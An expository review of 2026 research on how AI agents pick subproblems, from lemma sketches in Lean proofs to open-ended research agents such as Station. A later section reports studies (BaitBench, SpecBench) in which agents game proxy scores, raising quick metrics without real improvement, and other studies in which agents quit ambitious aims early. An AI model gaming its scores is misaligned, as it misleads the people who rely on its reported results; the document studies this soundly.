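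Once Lean accepts the sketch, the lemmas are certain to imply the theorem. Each unproved lemma becomes a separate problem, which another agent can prove or split again without reading the rest. When agents have proved them all, the platform automatically marks the main theorem as proved. Later sketches can then import the same lemmas, even across projects.

The three lemmas are useful only together, so a rule that scored each one alone would reject them all. The sketch shows that they are enough together before anyone tries to prove them. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system for verifying that computer tasks meet their deadlines, runs the same kind of check in the Rocq proof assistant. If an agent fails to prove one subgoal, the system splits that subgoal further and keeps those already proved.

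A sketch can pass this check even when its lemmas are not worth attempting. Anything follows from a false statement, so a sketch that relies on a false lemma can pass. A sketch whose only lemma restates the original theorem can also pass. An agent therefore has to judge whether a lemma is likely to be true and whether it is easier to prove than the theorem.

Agents on Prove2Me can show that a lemma is false by proving its negation. In the project on Huang's theorem, one agent's sketch relied on a lemma that another agent disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof. Chen and colleagues describe no formula for ranking the lemmas that remain open. Agents instead work from an ordered list of milestones, important intermediate results that a human organiser selects, usually from the source paper or textbook.

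Other provers have explicit rules for giving up on a lemma. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) limits how much it tries to repair failed proofs of each lemma. In a worked example, the program corrected the statement of one lemma and added a second to supply what was missing. When the second lemma reached this limit, the program replaced it with smaller ones. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) stops splitting after 20 levels by default. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports that its system abandoned a line of work 52 times and recorded the reason each time, so that later plans would avoid the same dead ends.

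*Prover Agent* (2025) explains mathematically when splitting a proof into lemmas helps. Suppose a proof has six steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds with probability p⁶, so the model needs 1/p⁶ attempts on average. If the steps are divided between two lemmas that the model proves separately, it has to get fewer steps right in each attempt. The table gives the average number of attempts, excluding the work of combining the lemmas.

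| Chance of getting each step right | Whole proof at once | Two lemmas of three steps | Lemmas of one and five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 16 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Splitting a proof into lemmas saves a lot of work when the steps are hard and wastes a little when they are easy. *Prover Agent* proves this more generally and shows that lemmas should divide the steps as evenly as possible. Its theorems assume that the proof already has identifiable steps, so they help a prover group the steps but not find them.

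### Who chose the steps in the large projects of 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to write a proof that Lean could check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, people's only mathematical input was occasional remarks about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

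People had nonetheless supplied the main steps, because the agents followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's proof. It specified which deep theorems they needed and how these fitted together. The agents filled in this outline with about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, where they used the dependency graph to choose what to prove next.

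Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before others worked on it, and they caught several false ones this way. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a lemma another agent had expected to take days depended on a theorem the project had estimated would take months. On the fifth day, an agent realised that a known argument proved one step directly, without a result the step had been connected with, so the arrow from the step to that result disappeared, as the arrow to the seasonal study of syphilis had.

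The agents were poor at predicting how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. Such errors would badly distort a ranking of lemmas by expected benefit and effort. The errors did less harm here because the agents were following a known proof, so they mostly had to choose an order of work and seldom had to choose between rival ideas. Most of the lemmas on their list had to be proved eventually, and all but about 800 of the roughly 30,300 theorems they proved on the platform were part of the final proof.

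People supplied even more of the plan for formalising the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents on the project for 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the initial blueprint on the project's website. The blueprint gave the agents 108 milestones drawn from 139 published works.

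Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published plan. The most substantial was in work on the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Cureton and colleagues used a different route. So even formalising a published proof sometimes requires finding new intermediate steps, though here the rest of the proof showed exactly what those steps had to achieve.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is better evidence about finding a proof, because there was no complete proof to follow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that its agents proved that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

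People made several of the larger choices. OpenAI's researchers began the project after hearing rumours that two famous problems had been solved. They assigned different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents and added easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. The researchers then decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They later used another AI system, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

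The Euler result had value of information in Good and Hosiasson's sense, because it changed what the researchers did next. They don't report calculating that value, and they say the result surprised them.

The agents also started from an existing strategy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who layered infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their method had not produced a breakdown with a sufficiently smooth force. The agents found the missing step, which experts had failed to find. Finding it was a much harder subproblem than filling in a published outline, and no person selected the lemmas one by one.

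Finding the proof took about 130 billion tokens (units of text a model produces), compared with six billion for Fermat's Last Theorem. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, but it is consistent with the idea that agents without a known proof have to try many more approaches that fail. OpenAI could do this because it had thousands of agents. It does not say how many of their lemmas ended up in the proof.

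### Useful lemmas and interesting ones

A lemma essential to one proof may be of little interest elsewhere. The Fermat agents proved several famous theorems only in the special cases they needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing these as the general theorems. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

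A project at Imperial College London, led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, takes a different approach to the same theorem. Its members write general results that others can read and reuse, and add them to Mathlib as they go. For now, they assume some of the deep theorems that the agents proved. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn a great deal from the agents' achievement about what formalisation can now do, but nothing about mathematics.

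Two teams can choose different lemmas and both be right, because how much significance a lemma inherits depends on the team's goal. A team that only wants to verify Fermat's Last Theorem should prove the special case of a lemma if that is easier, while a team that wants to build a library has reason to spend longer on the general version.

Prove2Me gives contributors credit when other proofs import their statements, to encourage more widely useful work. This credit is a proxy, much like a citation count. A routine fact that hundreds of proofs need could earn more credit than a surprising theorem that few people have yet found a use for.

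Researchers have also tried to compute how interesting a piece of mathematics is in itself. Douglas Lenat's program AM, from 1976, started with about a hundred elementary concepts, mainly about sets, and about 250 rules of thumb. The rules generated tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and gave each a numerical priority based on the reasons for doing it. Some rules favoured extreme cases, such as numbers with very few divisors, which led AM to the primes. It later conjectured that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorisation into primes.

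AM then stopped producing good ideas. Its rules suited sets but were less useful for the concepts it had built from sets. Lenat concluded that such a program would also have to invent new rules. Lenat and John Seely Brown later argued that AM had worked partly because small changes to programs in Lisp, the language it used, often produced meaningful mathematical concepts.

Simon Colton's program HR, which followed in the late 1990s, used more explicit scores, including how many objects a concept applied to, how unusual a grouping of objects it produced and how complicated its definition was. HR came up with refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of their own divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by six. Mathematicians had already defined the same numbers, which suggests that the scores reflected something that people find interesting. But the user had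 to choose how to weight the scores. Two concepts with the same scores might also differ greatly in what they helped mathematicians to prove.

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) replaces such fixed scores with learned ones. Its method, EvoAbstract, uses a language model to write and improve small programs that score mathematical objects given the theory developed so far. The learned scores worked significantly better than fixed ones for discovering concepts in elementary number theory and the theory of finite fields. Mathematicians already know which concepts are important in these areas, so the experiments are weaker evidence that learned scores would work in unfamiliar mathematics.

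*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) aims to find out what makes results interesting to mathematicians, so that discovery systems can select their output by the same standard. This suits Kitcher's account, on which curiosity is a source of significance only because people feel it. But a program that learned mathematicians' present tastes might still pass over a result they would later value, as Mendel's contemporaries did with his work on peas.

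### How much depends on the checker

These systems show that machines can find and prove large numbers of lemmas that serve a distant goal, without a person approving each one. This counts against the view that choosing a subproblem always takes human judgement. It gives weaker support to the view that subproblems can be ranked by calculation, because the agents succeeded with poor forecasts and no reliable measure of how much each lemma mattered. When they chose badly, a failed proof or a counterexample often revealed the mistake before they had wasted much work.

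In most sciences, mistakes cost more and are harder to detect than in mathematics. Biologists who want to know how cells become specialised cannot submit a sketch to a computer and learn that four particular experiments would together answer the question. They may run all four and still disagree about what the results show. The provers' methods should transfer best to work such as software verification, where people can state the goal exactly and test a proposed step with little effort.

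Even in mathematics, a proof assistant checks only the formal statement it is given, which may not mean what people intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 percent of the proved statements were faithful to the originals. On Prove2Me, people therefore review the main goal, its definitions and the milestones before agents begin. They need not review the other lemmas, because a badly chosen lemma can waste effort but cannot make Lean accept a false theorem. In a laboratory, by contrast, if an experiment on cells uses a faulty test, later experiments may build on the result, and the error can end up in the answer to the main question.

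## What AI research systems do when given only the main question

In most empirical research, no program can check an agent's next step within seconds. Even so, some researchers have given AI agents a broad question and let them choose the experiments. Their results show which intermediate questions the agents pursued and how these compare with the ones people chose.

### How much of a published answer agents recover

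Du and Chung (2026) made this comparison in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, using three papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave agents each paper's main question and the materials for studying it, but withheld the findings and cut off internet access. One question was whether a neural network that plays a box-pushing puzzle game forms plans. Another was whether a few underlying patterns account for most of a language model's output. The third was how recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, represent time and divide up their limited memory.

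The agents worked in Station, a simulated research community in which six agents, running on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, choose their own directions, order experiments and publish papers that the others can read. A run lasts 300 rounds, called ticks, and each agent acts once per round. Before the runs, Du and Chung split each paper's main findings into 10 to 12 smaller ones. An AI evaluator credited Station with a finding only if its final report stated the finding and gave evidence for it. One of the planning paper's authors checked six reports without knowing which system had produced them, and agreed with the evaluator on 64 of 66 judgements.

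Du and Chung tested two centrally controlled systems on the same questions, with at least as much time for running experiments. In Codex Multiagent-v2, a lead agent assigns tasks, while AI Scientist-v2 searches through a tree of experiments. The table shows the percentage of findings that each system recovered, averaged over three runs. It gives a range for AI Scientist-v2 because Du and Chung tested that system with three models.

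| Main question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a puzzle-playing network | 75.8 | 6.1 | 6.1–19.2 |
| Patterns in a language model's output | 70.4 | 33.3 | 32.4–37.0 |
| Time and memory in recurrent networks | 41.9 | 6.7 | 0.0–11.1 |
| Average | 62.7 | 15.4 | 14.4–20.6 |

On the first two questions, Station did best on findings that agents could reach directly from the starting materials. It recovered 99 percent of the findings about whether the puzzle network's internal state reveals its future moves, but 61 percent of those about changing the plan by altering that state. On the language model, it recovered every finding about whether the patterns exist, but only 19 percent of those about using them to predict or generate text. An agent can't ask about changing the plan or using the patterns until it has answered the earlier questions, and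 it then has to notice that the later ones are worth asking.

Scoring against a single paper counts a different but worthwhile path as a miss. For example, one item on the planning list required a test on puzzles designed to have both a short and a long solution. An agent that had shown the same thing with other puzzles would have received no credit for that item. To see what the scoring might have missed, Du and Chung asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with its findings. The author gave 18 of them only 1 or 2 points out of 5, commenting that they dwelt on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. The other six got 3 points or more. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one rater who had already answered the question in a particular way, but it suggests that most of the unscored work was not worthwhile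 research that the scoring had missed.

The scores may also overstate what the agents can do. The planning paper appeared in April 2025, and some of the models may have seen it in training. The report also had to contain evidence, so recalling a finding wouldn't have been enough, but it could have helped an agent pick the right experiment.

Du and Chung also gave the agents two questions that had no paper to score against. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a language model passes on a trait, such as a fondness for cats, to another model trained only on number sequences that the first one wrote. The agents found that the transfer grew and then shrank as they enlarged the adjustable part of the second model. They asked why, and found that a few learned directions accounted for most of the preference. They then restored the transfer in one of the larger versions by adjusting only the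 model's early layers. Du and Chung confirmed this result with five animals. Other researchers independently reported the first two findings after the cutoff date of the agents' training data.

Each of these questions followed sensibly from the one before, but the pattern they were based on depended partly on the agents' settings. Lawrence Feng later showed that the rise and fall disappears if researchers tune the learning rate for each size and use enough data.

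### Easy questions and early exits

Du and Chung see a streetlight effect in the agents' choices, named after the joke about a person who looks for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. In the study of recurrent networks, agents often tried to improve the networks' memory, since they could immediately see from a score whether a change had helped. The paper's goal was to explain how the networks hold and lose information. Station recovered only 7 percent of the findings about how some networks abruptly discard what they no longer need.

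Two additions to Station are meant to counter this tendency. The first OpenAI-model agent to publish a paper becomes the Supervisor and stops running experiments. After a short period of free exploration, every other agent must send the Supervisor a proposal explaining why a serious human researcher would care about its research direction, and must commit to that direction for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor must not suggest topics. It approves most proposals, checks on progress every 10 or 20 ticks, and refuses almost every request to change direction early.

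The other addition, Meta Reflection, interrupts each agent every 50 ticks. For three turns, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 takes over the agent's dialogue and reviews its work in the role of an outside human expert. The system picks the topic at random from a list. Topics include whether the agent drops ideas after a few failures and whether it keeps making small changes to one method. Another is which smaller problems a human researcher would solve first, and the reviewer then picks one of them for the agent. In one run, an agent was analysing how the puzzle network tracks walls, which never move. After a reflection, it applied the same analysis to the boxes, whose positions matter to the plan.

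When Du and Chung removed both additions, recovery on the planning question fell from 75.8 to 57.9 percent. Most of the loss was in findings about altering the network's plans, which build on earlier results. Agents also stayed with a project for 55.5 ticks on average instead of 67, though the Supervisor's ban on early changes accounts for part of that difference. The test covered one question and three runs, and because both additions were removed together, it doesn't show which of them helped. Extra time by itself added little, since Station had already recovered 61.2 percent of the findings across the three papers after 100 ticks, against 62.7 percent after 300.

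Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, watched agents give up on good ideas. They used two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar data. For each paper's research question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing time for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

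The agents' papers were both rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, although their first hypotheses had resembled the authors' own. The agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and wrote papers about the negative results. In the study of personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

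The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer. In fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and its criticisms overlapped heavily with those the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They gave the most damaging criticisms about the same attention as the trivial ones.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own methods. But the faults were obvious, and a repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all of them. The agents did handle the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical problem without help.

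### Giving agents a researcher's preferences

Agents may choose badly because nobody has told them what matters. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a record of one researcher's preferences would help. They used a simulated four-legged robot that has to cross a room full of pillars, and wanted to know which training methods produce controllers that still work when the pillars are closer together than in training. An earlier version of their system had drifted towards small refinements of whichever controller scored best.

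The new system pursues eleven lines of research. Before each experiment, an agent records a prediction and the result that would refute it, and no agent can change the record afterwards. Zhang and colleagues ran the system twice. In one run, agents consulted kkanbu, a stored model of a researcher's preferences, whenever they had to choose what to read, which experiment to run, what to analyse or how to proceed. In the other, they based these choices on the written instructions that both runs shared.

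Kkanbu contains 54 statements, each with a reason and a level of confidence, and 79 links that show which statements support, refine or challenge others. Twelve statements came directly from the researcher and the rest from interviews. One statement reads "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result to me".

| | With the preference model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments completed | 27 | 27 |
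| Hypotheses refuted | 20 | 19 |
| Best trained controller (score out of 100) | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Experiments on adjusting a controller after training | 5 | 0 |

The score is the percentage of successful crossings, with extra weight for crowded rooms. The trained controller with the highest score came from the run without kkanbu, after two failed experiments. Agents analysed the failures and found that the controllers were imitating an expert program that never stepped sideways. They taught the expert to sidestep and brake, then trained the same kind of controller on its new behaviour. The agents made this excellent choice of subproblem without a model of anyone's preferences. But agents in about seven lines of research had reached the same diagnosis before one of them acted on it.

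The agents explored more widely with kkanbu. They tried adjusting a finished controller, which the agents in the other run did not do, and kkanbu proposed a filter that changes the robot's commands when the robot is heading for a collision. The filter raised one controller's score from 87.5 to 92.4, the highest in either run. That score is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best of five settings using the same tests that produced it.

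Kkanbu was no better at forecasting. Its numerical predictions were often wrong even when its designs worked, its hypotheses succeeded no more often than those in the other run, and its boldest attempts led to the failures that used the most resources. Two lines of research were meant to find entirely new methods, but with kkanbu all their completed results were failures that the researchers did not think worth repeating.

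Zhang and colleagues also credit kkanbu with carrying lessons from one line of research to another. They froze the profile before the run, so this is hard to attribute to the stored preferences. The lessons must have reached kkanbu through what agents told it when they asked for advice, so a shared notebook might have had the same effect.

A different researcher operated each run, so the operators' skill may account for some of the differences. The shared instructions also reflected much of the researcher's taste, including the demand for mechanisms and the weight on crowded rooms. The experiment therefore measured what kkanbu added to instructions that already contained many of the same values. The appendix describes a plan to give the agents in the second run a fixed summary of the preferences, but Zhang and colleagues never built that version, so the results don't show whether kkanbu did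 better than such a summary would have.

### What agents ask when people set only the area

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) left even the main question to the agent. The instructions set only a broad area: applying a recent technology to a problem in society using public data. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote candidate questions, chose one and carried out the study. Fujimura reports all five runs, including the unimpressive ones.

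The agents wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, from the environment (17) and disasters and water (14) to cultural heritage (3). They discarded most of them because they couldn't get access to the technology, no public data could show whether an answer was right, the result followed from a definition, or somebody had already done something close to it. In one run, the agent dropped the second-highest-scoring candidate, whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls, because it couldn't obtain the software.

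A laboratory would drop a project for the same reason, so this need not be an error. But these filters led the runs to the same few resources, although none of the agents could see another's work. All five runs listed AlphaEarth, a set of satellite-image summaries, and four of the five final studies used summaries of this kind. The last two studies used the same American inventory of wetlands.

The agents chose their questions by adding up their own scores for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. Fujimura had decided that these five qualities should count equally, so the choice still depended on a person's value judgement. A second AI model criticised the leading candidates in each run. Its criticism changed how the agents made their comparisons or measurements, but never which question they chose. AI reviewers from two other companies gave the finished papers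 average novelty scores of 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they described the main answer as partly predictable from how the agents had set up the study.

The sentence that set the area strongly affected what the agents proposed. During development, agents instructed to work in computer science proposed studies of computer systems and AI tools. After Fujimura removed that restriction and added a sentence suggesting problems in society, 14 of the next 15 candidates were about such problems. In an earlier run, nearly half of the candidates concerned storage, compression and similar matters, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's own storage. Other things also changed during these development runs. The evaluation is limited too, since there were only five runs and no person has yet judged the papers.

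People who use AI show a similar narrowing. Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million research papers in a 2026 *Nature* study, and Bisht and colleagues summarise the results. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 percent fall in the range of topics that scientists studied and a 22 percent fall in their engagement with one another's work. The study shows that a tool can steer research towards subjects with plenty of data even when people make every choice. It is not evidence about what agents would choose themselves.

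In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared agents' ideas with the research people went on to do. They had agents write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, then looked for matches among papers that people published in the same areas in 2026. As a baseline, they used the rate at which human papers resemble one another. The agents' match rate was about 26 percent of that baseline for the literature cited and 18 percent for the ideas.

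Agents resembled people more in the problems they chose than in the approaches they proposed. When Zhong and colleagues assigned topics and let agents read earlier proposals, one set of agents covered nearly all the kinds of task and method in the human papers, but only about half of the combinations. This fits poorly with the argument that choosing a problem differs in kind from solving one, since these agents had more trouble proposing an approach than choosing a problem. For an agent given a main question, however, choosing an approach means choosing subproblems.

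A mismatch could mean that an agent had a good idea before anyone else did. To test this, eleven reviewers judged 192 documents, half of them proposals and half human papers, without knowing which were which. On a 100-point scale, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation but 20 points lower for the idea's chance of working. The gap in expected success was 15 points for proposals that matched a human paper and 26 for those that did not. Most of the unmatched proposals therefore seem to have been weaker ideas rather than good ones that people had not yet reached. The comparison somewhat favours the human papers, because their ideas had already held up when carried out. Reviewers may also undervalue unfamiliar ideas.

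### When a score stands in for the goal

Agents given a single number to improve may raise it without doing what people wanted. *BaitBench* (2026) tests for this in machine-learning research by planting an optional shortcut in each task. An agent that takes the shortcut does better on a public test but much worse on data it has not seen, and the benchmark uses the gap between the two results to tell real improvements from false ones. The paper reports that current models have difficulty avoiding these shortcuts, especially when the task is AI research itself.

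An appendix to *SpecBench* (2026) describes a large study of agents that improve computer code step by step. When agents tried to speed up programs for graphics chips, 73.8 percent of their optimisations raised the quick score that guided them without improving performance under more realistic conditions. In a set of algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8 percent. The problem became more common as the agents continued, rising from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. Prompting agents to criticise their own work cut the rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some of the chip tasks, but had no consistent effect in the algorithm problems and sometimes made things worse.

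These figures complicate the case for persistence. In Station, where there was no score, agents did better when they had to stay with a direction. But agents that follow a flawed score drift further from the goal the longer they continue. Ng, Harada and Russell's fix for bonus rewards would not help, because here the flawed score replaces the true reward instead of adding to it.

Selecting agents by score does not always make them exploit scores more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a process that repeatedly rewrites the software around a research agent and keeps versions with better grades. On 38 chip-programming tests not used in the selection, later versions exploited the score less often than earlier ones, although the grade did not measure such exploitation. The experiment does not show which rewrites caused the drop.

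Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their two studies, where the agents had a question to answer but no score to raise. The agents began with attractive claims and withdrew them when the evidence went against them. Some of the researchers considered settling early on a negative result a related fault, because it lets an agent finish without answering the question.

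### Learning to predict what will matter

Several groups have trained models to judge which research will be important, which could give agents the guidance they lack. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes Scientific Judge, a model trained on citations. Its judgements generalised to papers from later years and to fields outside its training data, and they remained accurate when the papers being compared had similar topics, dates and authors. The researchers then used these judgements to train a second model to propose ideas. In evaluations, its ideas scored higher for likely impact than those of strong general-purpose models.

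*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses records of institutions' past decisions instead of citations. The trained models predicted the outcomes with 85.5 percent accuracy in psychology but only 55.0 percent in public administration. They averaged 94.6 percent on the tenth of cases where they were most confident. In management, a model trained on decade-old decisions still did better than panels of experts and the leading general-purpose models.

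Such models may pick up some of the unstated skill that Polanyi described, but they learn to predict what their training records measure. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) notes that this line of work lacks clear signals of good judgement, and that researchers have instead used how quickly papers gather citations. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI gained citations while the range of topics shrank, so an agent that learned to propose whatever will attract citations could speed up that narrowing.

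A prediction about a whole paper may also be of little use in choosing a subproblem. A growth test on one yeast strain will never have citations of its own, and its importance depends on what the investigator already knows. An agent would need to predict how much each experiment will contribute to the main question, and neither citations nor institutions' decisions record that.

### Values, forecasts and persistence

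An agent may choose a poor subproblem because nobody has told it what people want, because it misjudges what an experiment will show, or because it abandons good work too soon. All three causes appear in the studies, but misjudgement explains more of the poor choices than either of the others.

A lack of values explains some of the results on recurrent networks. The question was how the networks represent time and balance the demands on their memory, and someone could reasonably answer it by finding out how to make the memory work better. The authors wanted an explanation of the mechanism, but the wording did not make that clear. An extra sentence might have changed what the agents did, as one did in Fujimura's development runs. Similarly, Kkanbu changed what the agents explored in the robot study without making them more successful, as one would expect from a source of values with no special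 knowledge of robots.

Station's proposals received low ratings for a different reason. The author who rated them objected only that the answers would contribute little to the agents' goal. In Kitcher's terms, the agents had overestimated the strength of a link. The reviewers in Zhong and colleagues' study found the same weakness when they doubted that the proposals would work.

Much of what looks like impatience may be misjudgement too. Suppose an agent thinks a hypothesis has a 40 percent chance of being true and tests it on a small dataset. The test would detect a real effect only 30 percent of the time, and never reports one that isn't there. If the test finds nothing, the hypothesis still has about a 32 percent chance of being true (0.28 ÷ 0.88). An agent that drops the idea at this point has mistaken a weak test for a strong one, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents seem to have done. Making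 agents stay with a direction for 60 ticks limits the damage from this mistake, but it also keeps them on directions they should drop.

The agents' failure to spend their budgets is harder to excuse. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could not keep the money, so more information was free in the sense of Good's theorem. They had hours left and a reviewer was still recommending rejection, so another well-chosen experiment could hardly have made things worse. Recognising this required no value judgement beyond the goal they already had.

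Some of this is improving as models get better. In Zhong and colleagues' blind review, proposals by Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025, scored 22.5 out of 100 overall, while those by the four models from 2026 scored between 36 and 47, and human papers scored 49. One of the newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, beat the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but not on feasibility or expected success. Progress was uneven, since Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, was rated about as highly as most of the 2026 models. The newer models also matched fewer of the ideas that people went on to pursue, even though they might have seen some of the 2026 papers in training.

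How people organise the agents also matters. Station used models from the same three companies as AI Scientist-v2 and recovered at least three times as many findings, though the two systems differ in too many ways to say which feature was responsible. Several of the models in Zhong and colleagues' study were small and cheap, and developers have released stronger models since the Station runs. None of these studies gave the same open-ended question to successive generations of the strongest models, which would be the most direct way to measure improvement. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, on a larger set of papers.
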